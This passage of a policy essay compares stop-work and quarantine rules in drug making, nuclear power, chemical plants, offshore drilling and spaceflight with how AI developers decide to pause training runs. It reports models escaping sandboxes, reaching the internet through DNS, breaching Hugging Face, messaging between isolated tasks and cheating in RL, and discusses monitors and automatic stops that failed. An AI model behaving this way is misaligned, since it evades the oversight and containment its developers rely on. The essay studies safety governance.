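Trials can also be too small. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) compared models trained on ten datasets. Models trained with 175 times less computation than a 760-million-parameter model generally responded to the choice of data much as the larger model did. At 370 times less, the match was poor on two of six tests. If the first ratio held for leading models, which nobody has shown, a trial would take about 0.6 per cent of the full run's computation. In the cost example, such a trial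 could replace many two-week holds.

Both studies measured how well models predict text, but a safety trial has to detect something harder to measure. If a behaviour appears only above a certain model size, as memorisation did in Gu and colleagues' experiments, a small model may show no trace of it. A developer can partly guard against this by running the trial with models of two or three sizes and several shares of the suspect material, to see whether the effect grows or the jump moves. The trial should also include prompts that resemble the suspect data, since Dubiński and colleagues' models looked normal without them. It also needs enough answers, because if a behaviour appears in 1 per cent of a model's answers, a sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example of it. The same formula applies to sampling documents.

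## What other high-risk engineering fields do

A developer that cannot predict how a data mix will change a large model still has to decide whether to start the training run. Engineers in older industries often face the same problem. Many of their rules for holding or stopping work specify who must examine what before work continues, without giving a figure for the danger.

### Drug manufacture: quarantine until release

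An American drug manufacturer must keep every lot of ingredients, containers and closures out of production until its quality control unit releases the lot. The rule is *§ 211.84 Testing and approval or rejection of components, drug product containers* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. Staff sample each shipment, run at least one test to confirm an ingredient's identity, and compare the results with written specifications for purity, strength and quality. The manufacturer must reject any lot that misses a specification. The regulation sets no sample size, so the manufacturer chooses one based on the variability of the material, the confidence it needs and the supplier's past record.

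The hold starts on arrival, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The equivalent for training data would be to keep each purchased dataset in storage that the training software cannot read until a reviewer releases it. Anthropic similarly requires repaired RL environments to pass a new review before they return to training.

A manufacturer may accept a supplier's own analysis in place of most tests if it also runs an identity test and periodically checks that the supplier's results are reliable. A developer could similarly accept most of a data vendor's provenance records and re-examine a sample from time to time.

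eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* gives the unit authority to approve or reject ingredients, unfinished products and finished drugs, as well as the procedures and specifications that affect quality. Without that last power, a production manager in a hurry could pass a bad lot by loosening the specification. The unit is part of the company, and the section does not say to whom its head reports. In practice many units fall short. For years, inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have cited quality units that lack written procedures, or don't follow them, more often than almost any other fault in drug plants.

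One of the rules does use a number. Under eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review*, the quality control unit reviews a batch's records before releasing it, and the company must investigate any unexplained yield outside the percentages it set in advance. If a process normally turns 100 kg of ingredients into 97 to 99 kg of tablets but one day produces 90 kg, the shortfall may be harmless, but the company has to investigate if staff can't explain it. An AI developer could set this kind of limit today. If a filter usually removes 4 to 6 per cent of a web crawl and suddenly removes 1 per cent, the filter may have failed, and the developer can justify an investigation without a dose curve.

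Quarantining material until it has been tested catches only the problems that the tests can detect. In 2007 and 2008, someone in the Chinese supply chain for heparin, a blood thinner made from pig intestines, mixed in a cheaper substance that was similar enough to pass the standard tests. Manufacturers had quarantined and tested the material as the rules required. The FDA received reports of dozens of deaths before chemists identified the contaminant with more sensitive methods, and the standard tests improved only after patients had died. An attacker who knows which checks a developer runs on its training data could similarly design harmful data to pass them.

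### Nuclear power: written questions about every change

The operator of a nuclear plant makes too many changes for the regulator to approve each one. eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* determines which changes need approval. Each plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents its engineers have analysed. The operator may change what the report describes without prior approval if the change doesn't alter the technical specifications in the plant's licence and meets none of eight criteria.

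Four criteria cover changes that would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency or consequences of an accident or malfunction. Two cover changes that could lead to a type of accident, or a malfunction result, that nobody has analysed. Another applies if the change would alter or exceed a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material, and the last applies if the operator departs from the calculation method in the plant's own report. Only the barrier criterion uses a numerical limit, which comes from the same report.

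The operator does this screening itself. It keeps written reasons for each decision not to seek approval and sends a summary to the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), at least every 24 months. If a change meets any criterion, the operator must wait for a licence amendment.

When the NRC rewrote the rule, it explained in the Federal Register (1999) how an operator might get around it. An operator could evaluate several changes together so that the benefit of one hides the harm of another, much as adding human-written text lowers the share of synthetic text without removing any. It could also revise its calculation method first, then show that a later change passes under the new method. The rule therefore treats a new method as a change in its own right. By the same reasoning, a developer that replaces its synthetic-text detector should have the new one approved before relying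 on its results.

In the NRC's pump example, a safety report may not mention the pump's bearings, but the operator must still evaluate new bearings if they could affect what the pump does. Similarly, an approved training plan might list an RL environment but not the software library its grader uses, even though an update to that library could change every score.

#### San Onofre

The best-known dispute over the rule concerns the San Onofre plant in California. Its operator, Southern California Edison, replaced the steam generators, which use the reactor's heat to make steam, in one unit in 2010 and another in 2011. The company had concluded from its evaluation that it didn't need an amendment, apart from some changes to the technical specifications. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and the company found heavy wear in more than 100 tubes. The estimated radiation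 dose to the public was about 0.00005 millirem, against an annual limit of 100, but the company closed both units permanently in 2013.

The NRC's staff traced the wear to a design error. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) reports that conditions inside the generators were more severe than the designers' models had predicted. Nobody had noticed the error when the company answered the eight questions, so the answers couldn't reflect it. The staff concluded that the rule was still adequate, because it determines only whether a change needs the regulator's approval. A separate rule requires people other than the original designers to verify a design, and the company had broken that rule.

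The NRC's inspector general was more critical of how the agency had supervised the screening. *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2014) examined whether the company had needed an amendment and whether the NRC's review of one could have revealed the problem. It found that inspectors had missed weaknesses in the company's evaluation in 2009. The company had changed at least 14 calculation methods without mentioning them in its screening, as Dapas and colleagues acknowledge. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*, a former NRC regional official told the inquiry that the company should have applied for an amendment and that the NRC would not have approved the design.

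The staff are right that eight questions can't expose a flaw that nobody has noticed. But the answers also determined whether a second group of engineers would study the design before the plant used it. It is uncertain whether that group would have found the error, since the former official gave his opinion after the leak. If an AI developer's training team screened its own changes, it would also control whether anyone else reviewed them, so someone outside the team should regularly check a sample of the changes it didn't send for review.

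In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting operators use quantitative risk results to show that an increase is no more than minimal, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Operators can attempt these calculations because they have decades of records of how often pumps, valves and pipes fail. The NRC quotes the executive order behind the proposal as asking for "determinate and data-backed thresholds" where feasible. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the commission is expected to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027. The industry has worked with the word "minimal" since 1999.

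### Chemical plants: replacement in kind

American chemical plants that handle large amounts of dangerous substances have had to follow a "management of change" rule since 1992. Before changing a chemical, a piece of equipment or a procedure, the employer must consider the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. Affected workers must receive training before the process restarts. The rule exempts only replacements in kind, which are those that satisfy the design specification, so a fitter can swap a worn valve for another of the same specification without a review.

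The 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England is the standard example of why such a rule is necessary. Staff at the plant had found a crack in one of six linked reactors. They removed the reactor and connected the ones on either side with a temporary bent pipe so that production could continue. Nobody calculated the forces on the pipe, and the only drawing was a chalk sketch on the workshop floor. About two months later the pipe gave way, and the explosion killed 28 people. The staff had treated the work as routine plumbing. A rule on replacement in kind would have required a review without anyone having to recognise the danger, because the pipe plainly did not match the specification of the reactor it replaced.

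It is hard to write a specification for training data. If a specification covered only format and length, the number lists from van der Weijden and colleagues' Trump-loving teacher model would have counted as a replacement in kind for an ordinary teacher's lists. A specification for model-written data therefore has to name the model that generated the data and the instructions it received. A specification for web data would also need to limit the share of AI-written pages, which keeps rising even when the same sites are crawled again.

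### Offshore drilling: authority for every worker to stop

An explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers in 2010. In 2013 American regulators made stop-work authority compulsory offshore, under subpart S of the drilling regulations (30 CFR 250). Anyone on a rig, including contractors, may stop a job or refuse a task if they see an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Everyone else must comply at once. Work resumes only when the person with ultimate authority on the rig decides the danger has passed, and that person must record the decision in writing.

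One worker can therefore stop work, but can't restart it alone. How often workers stop work is hard to interpret, because a rig with no stoppages may be very safe or may have a crew that is afraid to call one. Accident investigations provide better evidence, and they suggest that people stop work too rarely when it matters.

The Deepwater Horizon's owner had a stop-work policy before the explosion. On the day of the accident, a pressure test indicated that the well was not sealed, but the crew and the supervisors from BP, which had hired the rig, accepted a mistaken explanation and carried on. In a survey a few weeks earlier, only about half of the workers interviewed felt they could report risky actions without reprisal. The US Chemical Safety Board found a similar reluctance to use stop-work authority at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. In 2012, the refinery kept a unit running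 while staff worked on a leaking pipe. The pipe ruptured and engulfed 19 workers in a cloud of flammable vapour. They all escaped before or soon after it caught fire.

Similar authority would help an AI developer when an employee notices something that no monitor measures. For example, someone might have noticed when Mythos Preview began writing notes to an absent reviewer. But a standard of imminent danger would work poorly for data, because a faulty environment seldom looks dangerous to the person reading it. A better standard would let any employee who raises a concern in writing keep the dataset out of training until a named person has answered it.

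### Spaceflight: launching outside past experience

The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch. They were worried about the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints. On the coldest previous launch, the seals had been at about 12 °C and hot gas had got past some of them. The forecast for Challenger's launch was much colder. NASA officials challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. A seal failed, and all seven crew members died.

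The engineers didn't know at what temperature the seals would fail, and 12 °C was only the coldest temperature they had experience with. The NASA officials also had a real counterargument, because gas had leaked past a seal on a warm day, at about 24 °C. If one looked only at the flights with damaged seals, temperature seemed to matter little.

The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident compared seal damage with temperature across earlier shuttle flights, including those without damage. Seals had suffered damage on all four flights at about 17 °C or below, but on only 3 of the 20 flights at about 19 °C or above. This evidence existed before the launch, but nobody had put it in one chart. AI developers could easily make the same mistake if they examine training data only after a model misbehaves. To learn whether a property of the data predicts misbehavior, they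 also need to record that property for runs that went well.

The commission heard that contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that the engineers felt that evening that they had to prove it unsafe, which they could not do with their data. A rule that requires a hold when conditions fall outside past experience makes those who want to proceed show that it is safe. In AI, leading developers go beyond past experience in some respect with every large run, so a usable rule would have to cover only a few chosen properties, such as the share of text generated by the developer's own models.

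Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in 2003, again killing seven people, after insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck earlier shuttles without disaster, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. The investigation board recommended an independent technical authority that would control technical requirements and all waivers of them, and decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

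A dispute in 2006 showed the limits of such independence. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had made further changes to the foam. They could record their objection but couldn't stop the launch. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, though that doesn't prove Griffin was right.

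### The common pattern

| Field | Trigger | Response | Who decides | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug manufacture | A lot arrives | Quarantine | Quality control unit | In each product's specifications |
| Nuclear power | A change meets one of eight criteria | Wait for approval | Operator screens, regulator approves | Mostly none |
| Chemical plants | Any change except replacement in kind | Review before the change | People whom the employer names | None in the rule |
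| Offshore drilling | A worker sees imminent danger | Stop at once | Any worker stops, one person restarts | None |
| Spaceflight, as recommended after Columbia | A request to depart from a requirement | Wait for a ruling | Independent technical authority | In the requirements |

Except offshore, work waits by default once the trigger applies, and someone has to justify going ahead. The rules are also meant to give that decision, or at least a check on it, to people who aren't under pressure to produce.

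Precise numbers are useful only if someone has to obtain them and act on them. A better-supported limit might have saved Challenger, but it would have made no difference on the Deepwater Horizon, where the crew had a clear reading and explained it away, or at Flixborough, where nobody asked an engineer to do the calculation.

### Safety cases

Each of these rules controls one decision, whereas a safety case connects many such decisions in a single argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) identifies four components: the objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and it then goes to the people who decide whether to proceed. They should assume the system is unsafe unless the argument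 convinces them that it is safe enough.

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Their use spread after a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and 1980s. Critics of the older approach, which relied on detailed design rules, thought that companies could follow the rules without ever considering whether the whole system was safe. Buhl and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics of safety cases argue that they can create false confidence, because a good one is very hard to write and to review.

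A safety case can use evidence about training data without setting a fixed limit. Suppose the objective is that an RL run will not teach a model to cheat. The developer might argue that it has removed the known opportunities to cheat and would notice new ones in time. The evidence could include the review of each environment, an outside team's attempt to find faults that the review missed, and a test of how quickly the monitors detect a planted exploit. If 2 per cent of a sample was faulty, the developer would have to explain why that was acceptable for this run, and a reviewer could disagree.

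#### What assurance engineers criticise

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers and researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the method. Most AI safety cases they examined concern the decision to release a finished model, and typically rest on tests that found no dangerous ability or behaviour. In established fields, engineers begin the safety argument before anyone builds the system and continue it until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of choices engineers made throughout its design, and the tests before release are only part of the evidence.

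On this view, the choice of training data belongs in the safety case from the start. Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce whatever risk remains. In British practice, they continue until the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Feakins and colleagues illustrate this with knowledge about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They write that pre-training data is too large for developers to remove the hazard completely, so they turn to fine-tuning and further safeguards.

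Elimination is abandoned rather early in the example, since O'Brien and colleagues' filter kept hazardous biology out of small models effectively and with relatively little compute. If the same holds for large models, a developer would struggle to argue that filtering was not reasonably practicable.

Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes the case to justify a decision it has already made. A data threshold could easily contribute to this, since a team might report 4 per cent against a limit of 5 without checking what the 4 per cent contained.

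Part of their criticism is about emphasis. Buhl and colleagues mention that a safety case could inform the decision to begin a training run, but their main example is release. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for RL training partly meet this objection by requiring safety documentation before a run continues. But they cover only one stage, and Feakins and colleagues object to separate cases for separate stages because problems can pass from one stage to the next. For example, neither a safety case about RL environments nor one about the finished model would cover a habit that a model picks up from an older model's text.

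They concede that their own field lacks some of what AI would need. There are no established standards for what an AI developer's safety case must demonstrate, and nobody has settled which hazards it should cover. They expect many quantitative methods to transfer poorly to AI, particularly formal methods, which use mathematical proof and are already hard to apply to ordinary software. Multiplying probability by severity also gives little guidance when the worst outcome is human extinction, because even a tiny probability then seems to outweigh everything else.

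### What counts as sufficient training data

Assurance engineers have written some guidance on training data, mostly for robots and vehicles. *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data*, from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, covers whether the data is good enough for the trained system to meet its defined safety requirements. The data must represent the system's operating environment and cover all its operating scenarios. Performance should not be much worse on test data than on training data, and the developer should show that training avoids reward hacking and harmful side effects. The guidance gives no percentages for these criteria.

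The developer of a warehouse robot can turn these requirements into a list. If the robot must stop for people, the data should include people standing, crouching and carrying boxes, in every kind of lighting in the warehouse. An inspector can check the data against the list and find no images of people crouching in dim light, so the dataset could fail even if none of its images were defective.

A general-purpose model has no such list, because its users may ask it to do almost anything. Developers can still apply the method to narrower parts of training. A team training a programming agent could list the situations in which the model should stop and report failure, then check whether the training environments include those situations and reward honest reports. The York guidance shows that missing data can be as dangerous as bad data, and a limit on bad data would not detect what is missing.

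### Where the analogy breaks down

Drug makers can reject a batch because they have a specification for it. Chemists know what pure heparin is, even though their tests once failed to distinguish it from a contaminant. Nobody can write a comparable specification for training data that won't make a model deceptive, because the same data affects different models differently.

The nuclear rule relies on a list of accidents that engineers have already analysed. An AI developer could compile a similar list of failures, but it would go out of date quickly. Researchers described both emergent misalignment and subliminal learning in 2025, so a list from 2024 would probably have contained neither. A screener using that list would have had little basis for judging whether new data could cause a type of failure that wasn't on it.

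Industrial rules also rely on engineers being able to study parts mostly separately. Replacing a valve does not usually change how a distant pump works. But in AI training, every dataset changes the same parameters, so a reviewer who approved each one separately could miss an interaction like the one in Dubiński and colleagues' recipe experiment.

Drug makers also have far more batches to learn from than AI developers have training runs. A record of successful runs, like a clean sample of documents, can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. After 3,000 good batches, a drug maker can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent of batches fail. After ten good training runs, a developer can be equally confident only that the failure rate is below 26 per cent. The shuttle's 24 flights before Challenger were compatible with a rate of up to 12 per cent. The 26 per cent figure is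 generous to AI developers, because it assumes that all the runs are alike, and every large training run is different.

This objection is much weaker for the materials that go into a run. A large developer may use tens of thousands of RL environments and many datasets, and it can track how often each supplier's work fails inspection. Quality control of environments can therefore be quite close to quality control in drug manufacture, even though a judgement about the whole run can't.

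An AI training run is easier to stop safely than a drilling operation or a rocket flight. A crew that stops drilling at the wrong moment may make a well more dangerous, which is why the offshore rule requires an orderly stop, and nobody can pause a rocket after lift-off. A developer can save a checkpoint, stop the processors and resume weeks later with the same model. The delay may be expensive, but pausing is rarely dangerous, so a developer can justify stopping on weaker evidence than a rig crew would need.

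### What transfers without a validated limit

Quarantine is the easiest of these practices to apply to AI training. A developer can keep every new dataset and environment out of training until someone outside the team that wants it has checked its origin, read a sample and approved it. The reviewer needs criteria, which can start with checkable facts, such as which model wrote the text and whether a correct solution passes the environment's tests.

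The nuclear screening questions also transfer, with some rewriting. A developer could ask the following about any change to an approved mix:

- Could the change give the model a kind of behaviour for which there is no test?
- Could it make a known failure more than minimally more likely?
- Did a different model write, filter or score any of the data?
- Has anyone changed a definition, detector or grader since the last approval?

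A "yes" to any question would send the change to reviewers, and a "no" would need a written reason. In the invented run, the training team wanted to repeat a trillion tokens of textbook passages. The answers to the last two questions are "no". For the second, the team would need some evidence, perhaps from a small trial, that a larger share of these passages does not strengthen a known fault. Without it, the change would go to review, whether the synthetic share was 27 per cent or 17 per cent.

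A developer can also set limits that flag unusual training data, as drug makers do for unusual yields. It can derive the normal range from its own records and require an explanation for any measurement outside it. A measurement outside the range doesn't necessarily indicate harm, so it should trigger a review, and the run should stop only if reviewers find a problem or can't explain the measurement.

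Of these features, automatic rejection transfers least well to AI training, because it requires a specification that separates good production lots from bad ones. Developers have such a specification for only a few properties of training data. A program can check whether a grader receives the chain of thought, and a reviewer can show that an impossible task rewards only cheating. No one can yet write a specification for the share of synthetic data in a pre-training mix.

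## Who should have the authority to stop a run

Nobody can yet specify a good training mix, so a person has to judge whether a suspicious measurement justifies stopping the run. In the invented run, the head of research, who understands the mix but also has to deliver the model on time, decided whether to approve the plan to repeat the textbook passages. A head of safety would lose less from a delay but would probably know less about the run.

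A company can split authority over a run, letting different people recommend a stop, order it, overrule the order and decide when training resumes. An employee who can order a stop achieves little if a manager can restart the run right away. The company also needs a rule for whether training continues or pauses while a decision is pending.

### Who can stop training today

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews evidence about dangerous abilities and recommends what to do. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a designee makes every final decision, including whether to accept the risk that remains. OpenAI says its leadership can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster", so a run can start on schedule even if the group is still debating.

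The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the final decision within the group. The group aims to recommend measures that reduce the risk with as little disruption to work as possible. The board of directors can reverse the chief executive's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. These powers are a useful check on a release planned weeks ahead, but an RL run can change a model a great deal before the directors meet.

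One rule leaves less discretion. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt its development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have reached that level in hacking. The company announced that it would slow Astra's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and some training continued under the strictest security controls. This may have complied with the rule, because the evidence was incomplete. But the leaders who had to follow the rule also decided when it applied and how much work it covered.

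OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a much faster procedure. If monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. They should therefore stop the run even if they are still unsure, and they don't need an executive's agreement first. OpenAI does not say who makes the decision when the three teams disagree. The procedure also covers only the model's behaviour, so an employee who found a batch of faulty RL tasks would not trigger it.

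On 20 September 2026, stopping a run took much longer than that. A model in training, which should have had no internet access, sent queries to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that translates domain names into numerical addresses. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the automatic stop failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Since detection was fast, the delay came from deciding to stop the run or carrying out that decision.

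IT之家 reports that OpenAI has since described a "Control Room" that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. It acts on the shared systems that run the models, so it works even if a research project's own off switch fails.

The stage reviews that OpenAI described in November 2026 leave the advisory group's role vague. OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board's committee, which doesn't guarantee that the group sees any particular decision. The reviews also take place between stages, so they don't settle who can stop a run during a stage. The September guidelines would go further by giving senior reviewers a veto, but OpenAI is still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into fixed practice.

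The advisory group also relies on other staff for its evidence. *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team and moved the work into other groups. That team had tested whether the company's models could help with biological or cyber attacks. The tests may well continue, but no team is now dedicated to them.

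#### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's abilities and safeguards allowed the company to proceed. They shared their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees that elects some of the directors. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, became the Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. He had the seniority and technical knowledge to stop a run, but little independence from the research.

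The policy once committed Anthropic to pausing if a model's abilities outran the company's safeguards. Anthropic weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. On those terms, someone who wants to stop a run has to show that the model is dangerous and that Anthropic has a significant lead, but safety staff are poorly placed to judge how far ahead the company is.

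Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, staff draw up a response plan when a model comes close to a dangerous level of ability, and committees such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve the plan. The framework does not name a person who can stop a run.

All three arrangements respond mainly to what a model can do or has done. Anthropic's reviewers can keep a flagged RL environment out of training. But apart from OpenAI's September proposals, none of the three companies has published a rule that would let its safety team stop a whole run because of what the data contains.

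### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed training during 2026.

| Work stopped | Trigger | Length | Cost the company stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL training on its latest models for release | Attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence about Astra | Two weeks, from late July | No sum |
| OpenAI: largest planned RL run | The same | Still on hold on 18 August | No sum |
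| OpenAI: training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | A model reached the internet on 20 September | 11 days, until 1 October | No sum |
| Anthropic: pre-training of a new base model | A wish for better protection against theft | More than a month | No sum, but a warning about revenue |

No measurement of the training data triggered any of these pauses. OpenAI responded to incidents and signs of dangerous ability, and Anthropic responded to the risk that someone might steal its model. Anthropic's freeze on its RL environments came closest to a data trigger, but it stopped changes to the tasks and not the training itself.

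The summer pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then examined each workload to decide whether it could resume. A pause also delays safety research, which needs the same models and computers. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first.

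Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that in September OpenAI would resume training only after it had confirmed the fix and attacked its own system further to look for other gaps. Singh, writing for Reuters, dates the escape to 2 September, but this looks like a misprint. Kahn gives the date as 20 September, citing OpenAI's technical report, and an 11-day pause from then ends on 1 October, which is also when Singh says training resumed.

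OpenAI used the pause to close the gap that had caused it and to have teams of its own AI agents try to escape. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the agents found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data.

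Anthropic put a hold on pre-training a new base model before the run began, so that it could strengthen its protection against the theft of parameters and other intellectual property (Hindustan Times, 2026). The delay became public through the documents for the company's planned share sale.

These accounts contain little information about what pauses cost. OpenAI writes that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but that includes much engineering work besides the pauses. It also estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20 per cent to the computation needed to run it. Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, but companies list even unlikely risks in such documents, and the warning included no estimate of the cost. Nobody outside the companies can therefore replace the invented figure of $8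 million for a two-week hold with a real one.

The list of pauses is also probably incomplete, and it favours stops that make a company look responsible. If a safety team requested a stop and an executive refused, the request would not appear in any announcement. According to tbreak, Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge described what OpenAI announced in August as "the case for safety by press release". She also asked if a company's own safeguards are enough when no government supervises them.

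### Arguments over a safety team's power

#### Deadlines and technical knowledge

People with a deadline for finishing a run have a reason to treat an ambiguous measurement as harmless, even if they are honest. Independent reviewers don't have that reason, but they may misread the evidence. Suppose a monitor finds that a model altered the tests in 8 per cent of its attempts. The engineer who built the training tasks may know that half of them ask the model to update outdated tests. A reviewer who didn't know this could stop the run over correct behaviour.

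The training team should explain the evidence, and someone else should decide whether to stop the run. The reviewer then needs to understand only the disputed evidence, not the whole run. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. With access to internal code, documents and some of the technical staff, they found several vulnerabilities within three weeks that the company had missed. This supports the view that outsiders can learn enough to decide, but a vulnerability is easy to prove because the finder can show how to exploit it. It is harder for a reviewer to show that a data mix will make a model deceptive.

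Independence also depends on appointments. If the chief executive can decline each year to reappoint a member of the safety committee, that member risks losing the seat by objecting repeatedly. A company could have the board appoint the head of safety for a longer fixed term and require the board's consent to dismiss them.

#### Early stops and false alarms

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July attack through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. With the 30-minute rule in force, staff should have stopped the agents about an hour after the escape. If the alert had gone to a committee that met the next afternoon, most of that lead time would have been lost. The test somewhat overstates the system's effectiveness, because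 OpenAI expanded the system after this attack.

The objection to letting staff stop a run immediately is that they will often do so unnecessarily. In the worked example on thresholds, 70 per cent of alarms were false. Each false stop leaves processors idle, and after several false stops colleagues may no longer take alarms seriously.

How much speed matters depends on the hazard. An agent attacking another company's computers does more damage every hour, and a short stop does little harm by comparison. Bad data usually does its harm more slowly. If staff learn on Tuesday that a source in a pre-training run is contaminated, waiting until Wednesday to stop wastes a day of computation, which a rollback discards anyway. An RL run is more urgent because the model may be learning to cheat, but even there Anthropic lost only three days of training when it rolled back Mythos Preview. Someone who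 judges data therefore needs the power to delay the start of a run more than the power to stop one within seconds. The exception is a model that is already writing or scoring training data for other models, since its faults can spread while people deliberate.

A stop is also easier to accept when people know what must happen before the run can resume. OpenAI's September pause had a stated condition for resuming. A data hold should have one too, for example that reviewers have read 500 more tasks or that the training team has removed the suspect source.

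#### Firm rules and judgement

If a rule requires a stop at a fixed point, safety staff don't have to persuade leaders on the day, and everyone knows in advance what will happen. But those leaders can often change the rule. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework*, and the leadership decides whether to adopt them. Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause before it ever had to announce a stop under it. By August 2026, OpenAI was also planning to rewrite its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), though the company presented the change as a tightening of standards.

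Written rules still have an advantage over unwritten judgement, because a company has to change them publicly. Journalists could report Anthropic's retreat only because its earlier promise was written down. If executives had always decided case by case, there would have been no record of their growing tolerance of risk.

Nobody knows what share of synthetic training data makes a model dangerous, so a rule that halts a run when that share reaches 25 per cent would be arbitrary. A company can still require procedures such as quarantining new data and answering objections in writing. These rules leave the assessment of the data to judgement, but they prevent a busy team from skipping it.

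#### Rivals that keep training

If only careful developers stop, less careful ones may reach dangerous abilities first. Anthropic's revised policy reflects this worry, and OpenAI's framework has a provision for it. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Even so, if every company had such a clause, the least careful one would influence the standards of all the others.

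No company has clearly lost its competitive position because of a short pause. OpenAI's two pauses of RL training lasted about 25 days in total, and the company still released a new model in November. The two leading American rivals both stopped work in the same period, so neither had the advantage of working without interruption. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that neither company was stopping altogether. These pauses don't show what effect a six-month pause would have.

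RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму* (2026) reports that OpenAI would prefer a common standard under which developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies are not at a commercial disadvantage. Until other developers and governments agree to something like this, each company has to decide alone.

The argument about rivals is weaker for many data problems than for dangerous abilities. A developer that trains on broken tasks gets a model that cheats on its users' work, so pausing to repair the tasks produces a better model, which partly makes up for the delay. A competitor that skips the repair gains a few days but sells a worse product. This reasoning fails when the harm falls on other people. Accurate text about dangerous viruses doesn't make a model less useful to customers, so a company that filters it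 out spends time and money that its competitors don't.

#### Power that nobody uses

Formal authority can go unused for years. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon had the right to stop the job before the rig exploded. At an AI company, the person who stops a run may have to explain to several hundred colleagues why their work is late. If that person owns shares, stopping a run before the company goes public could also cost them money.

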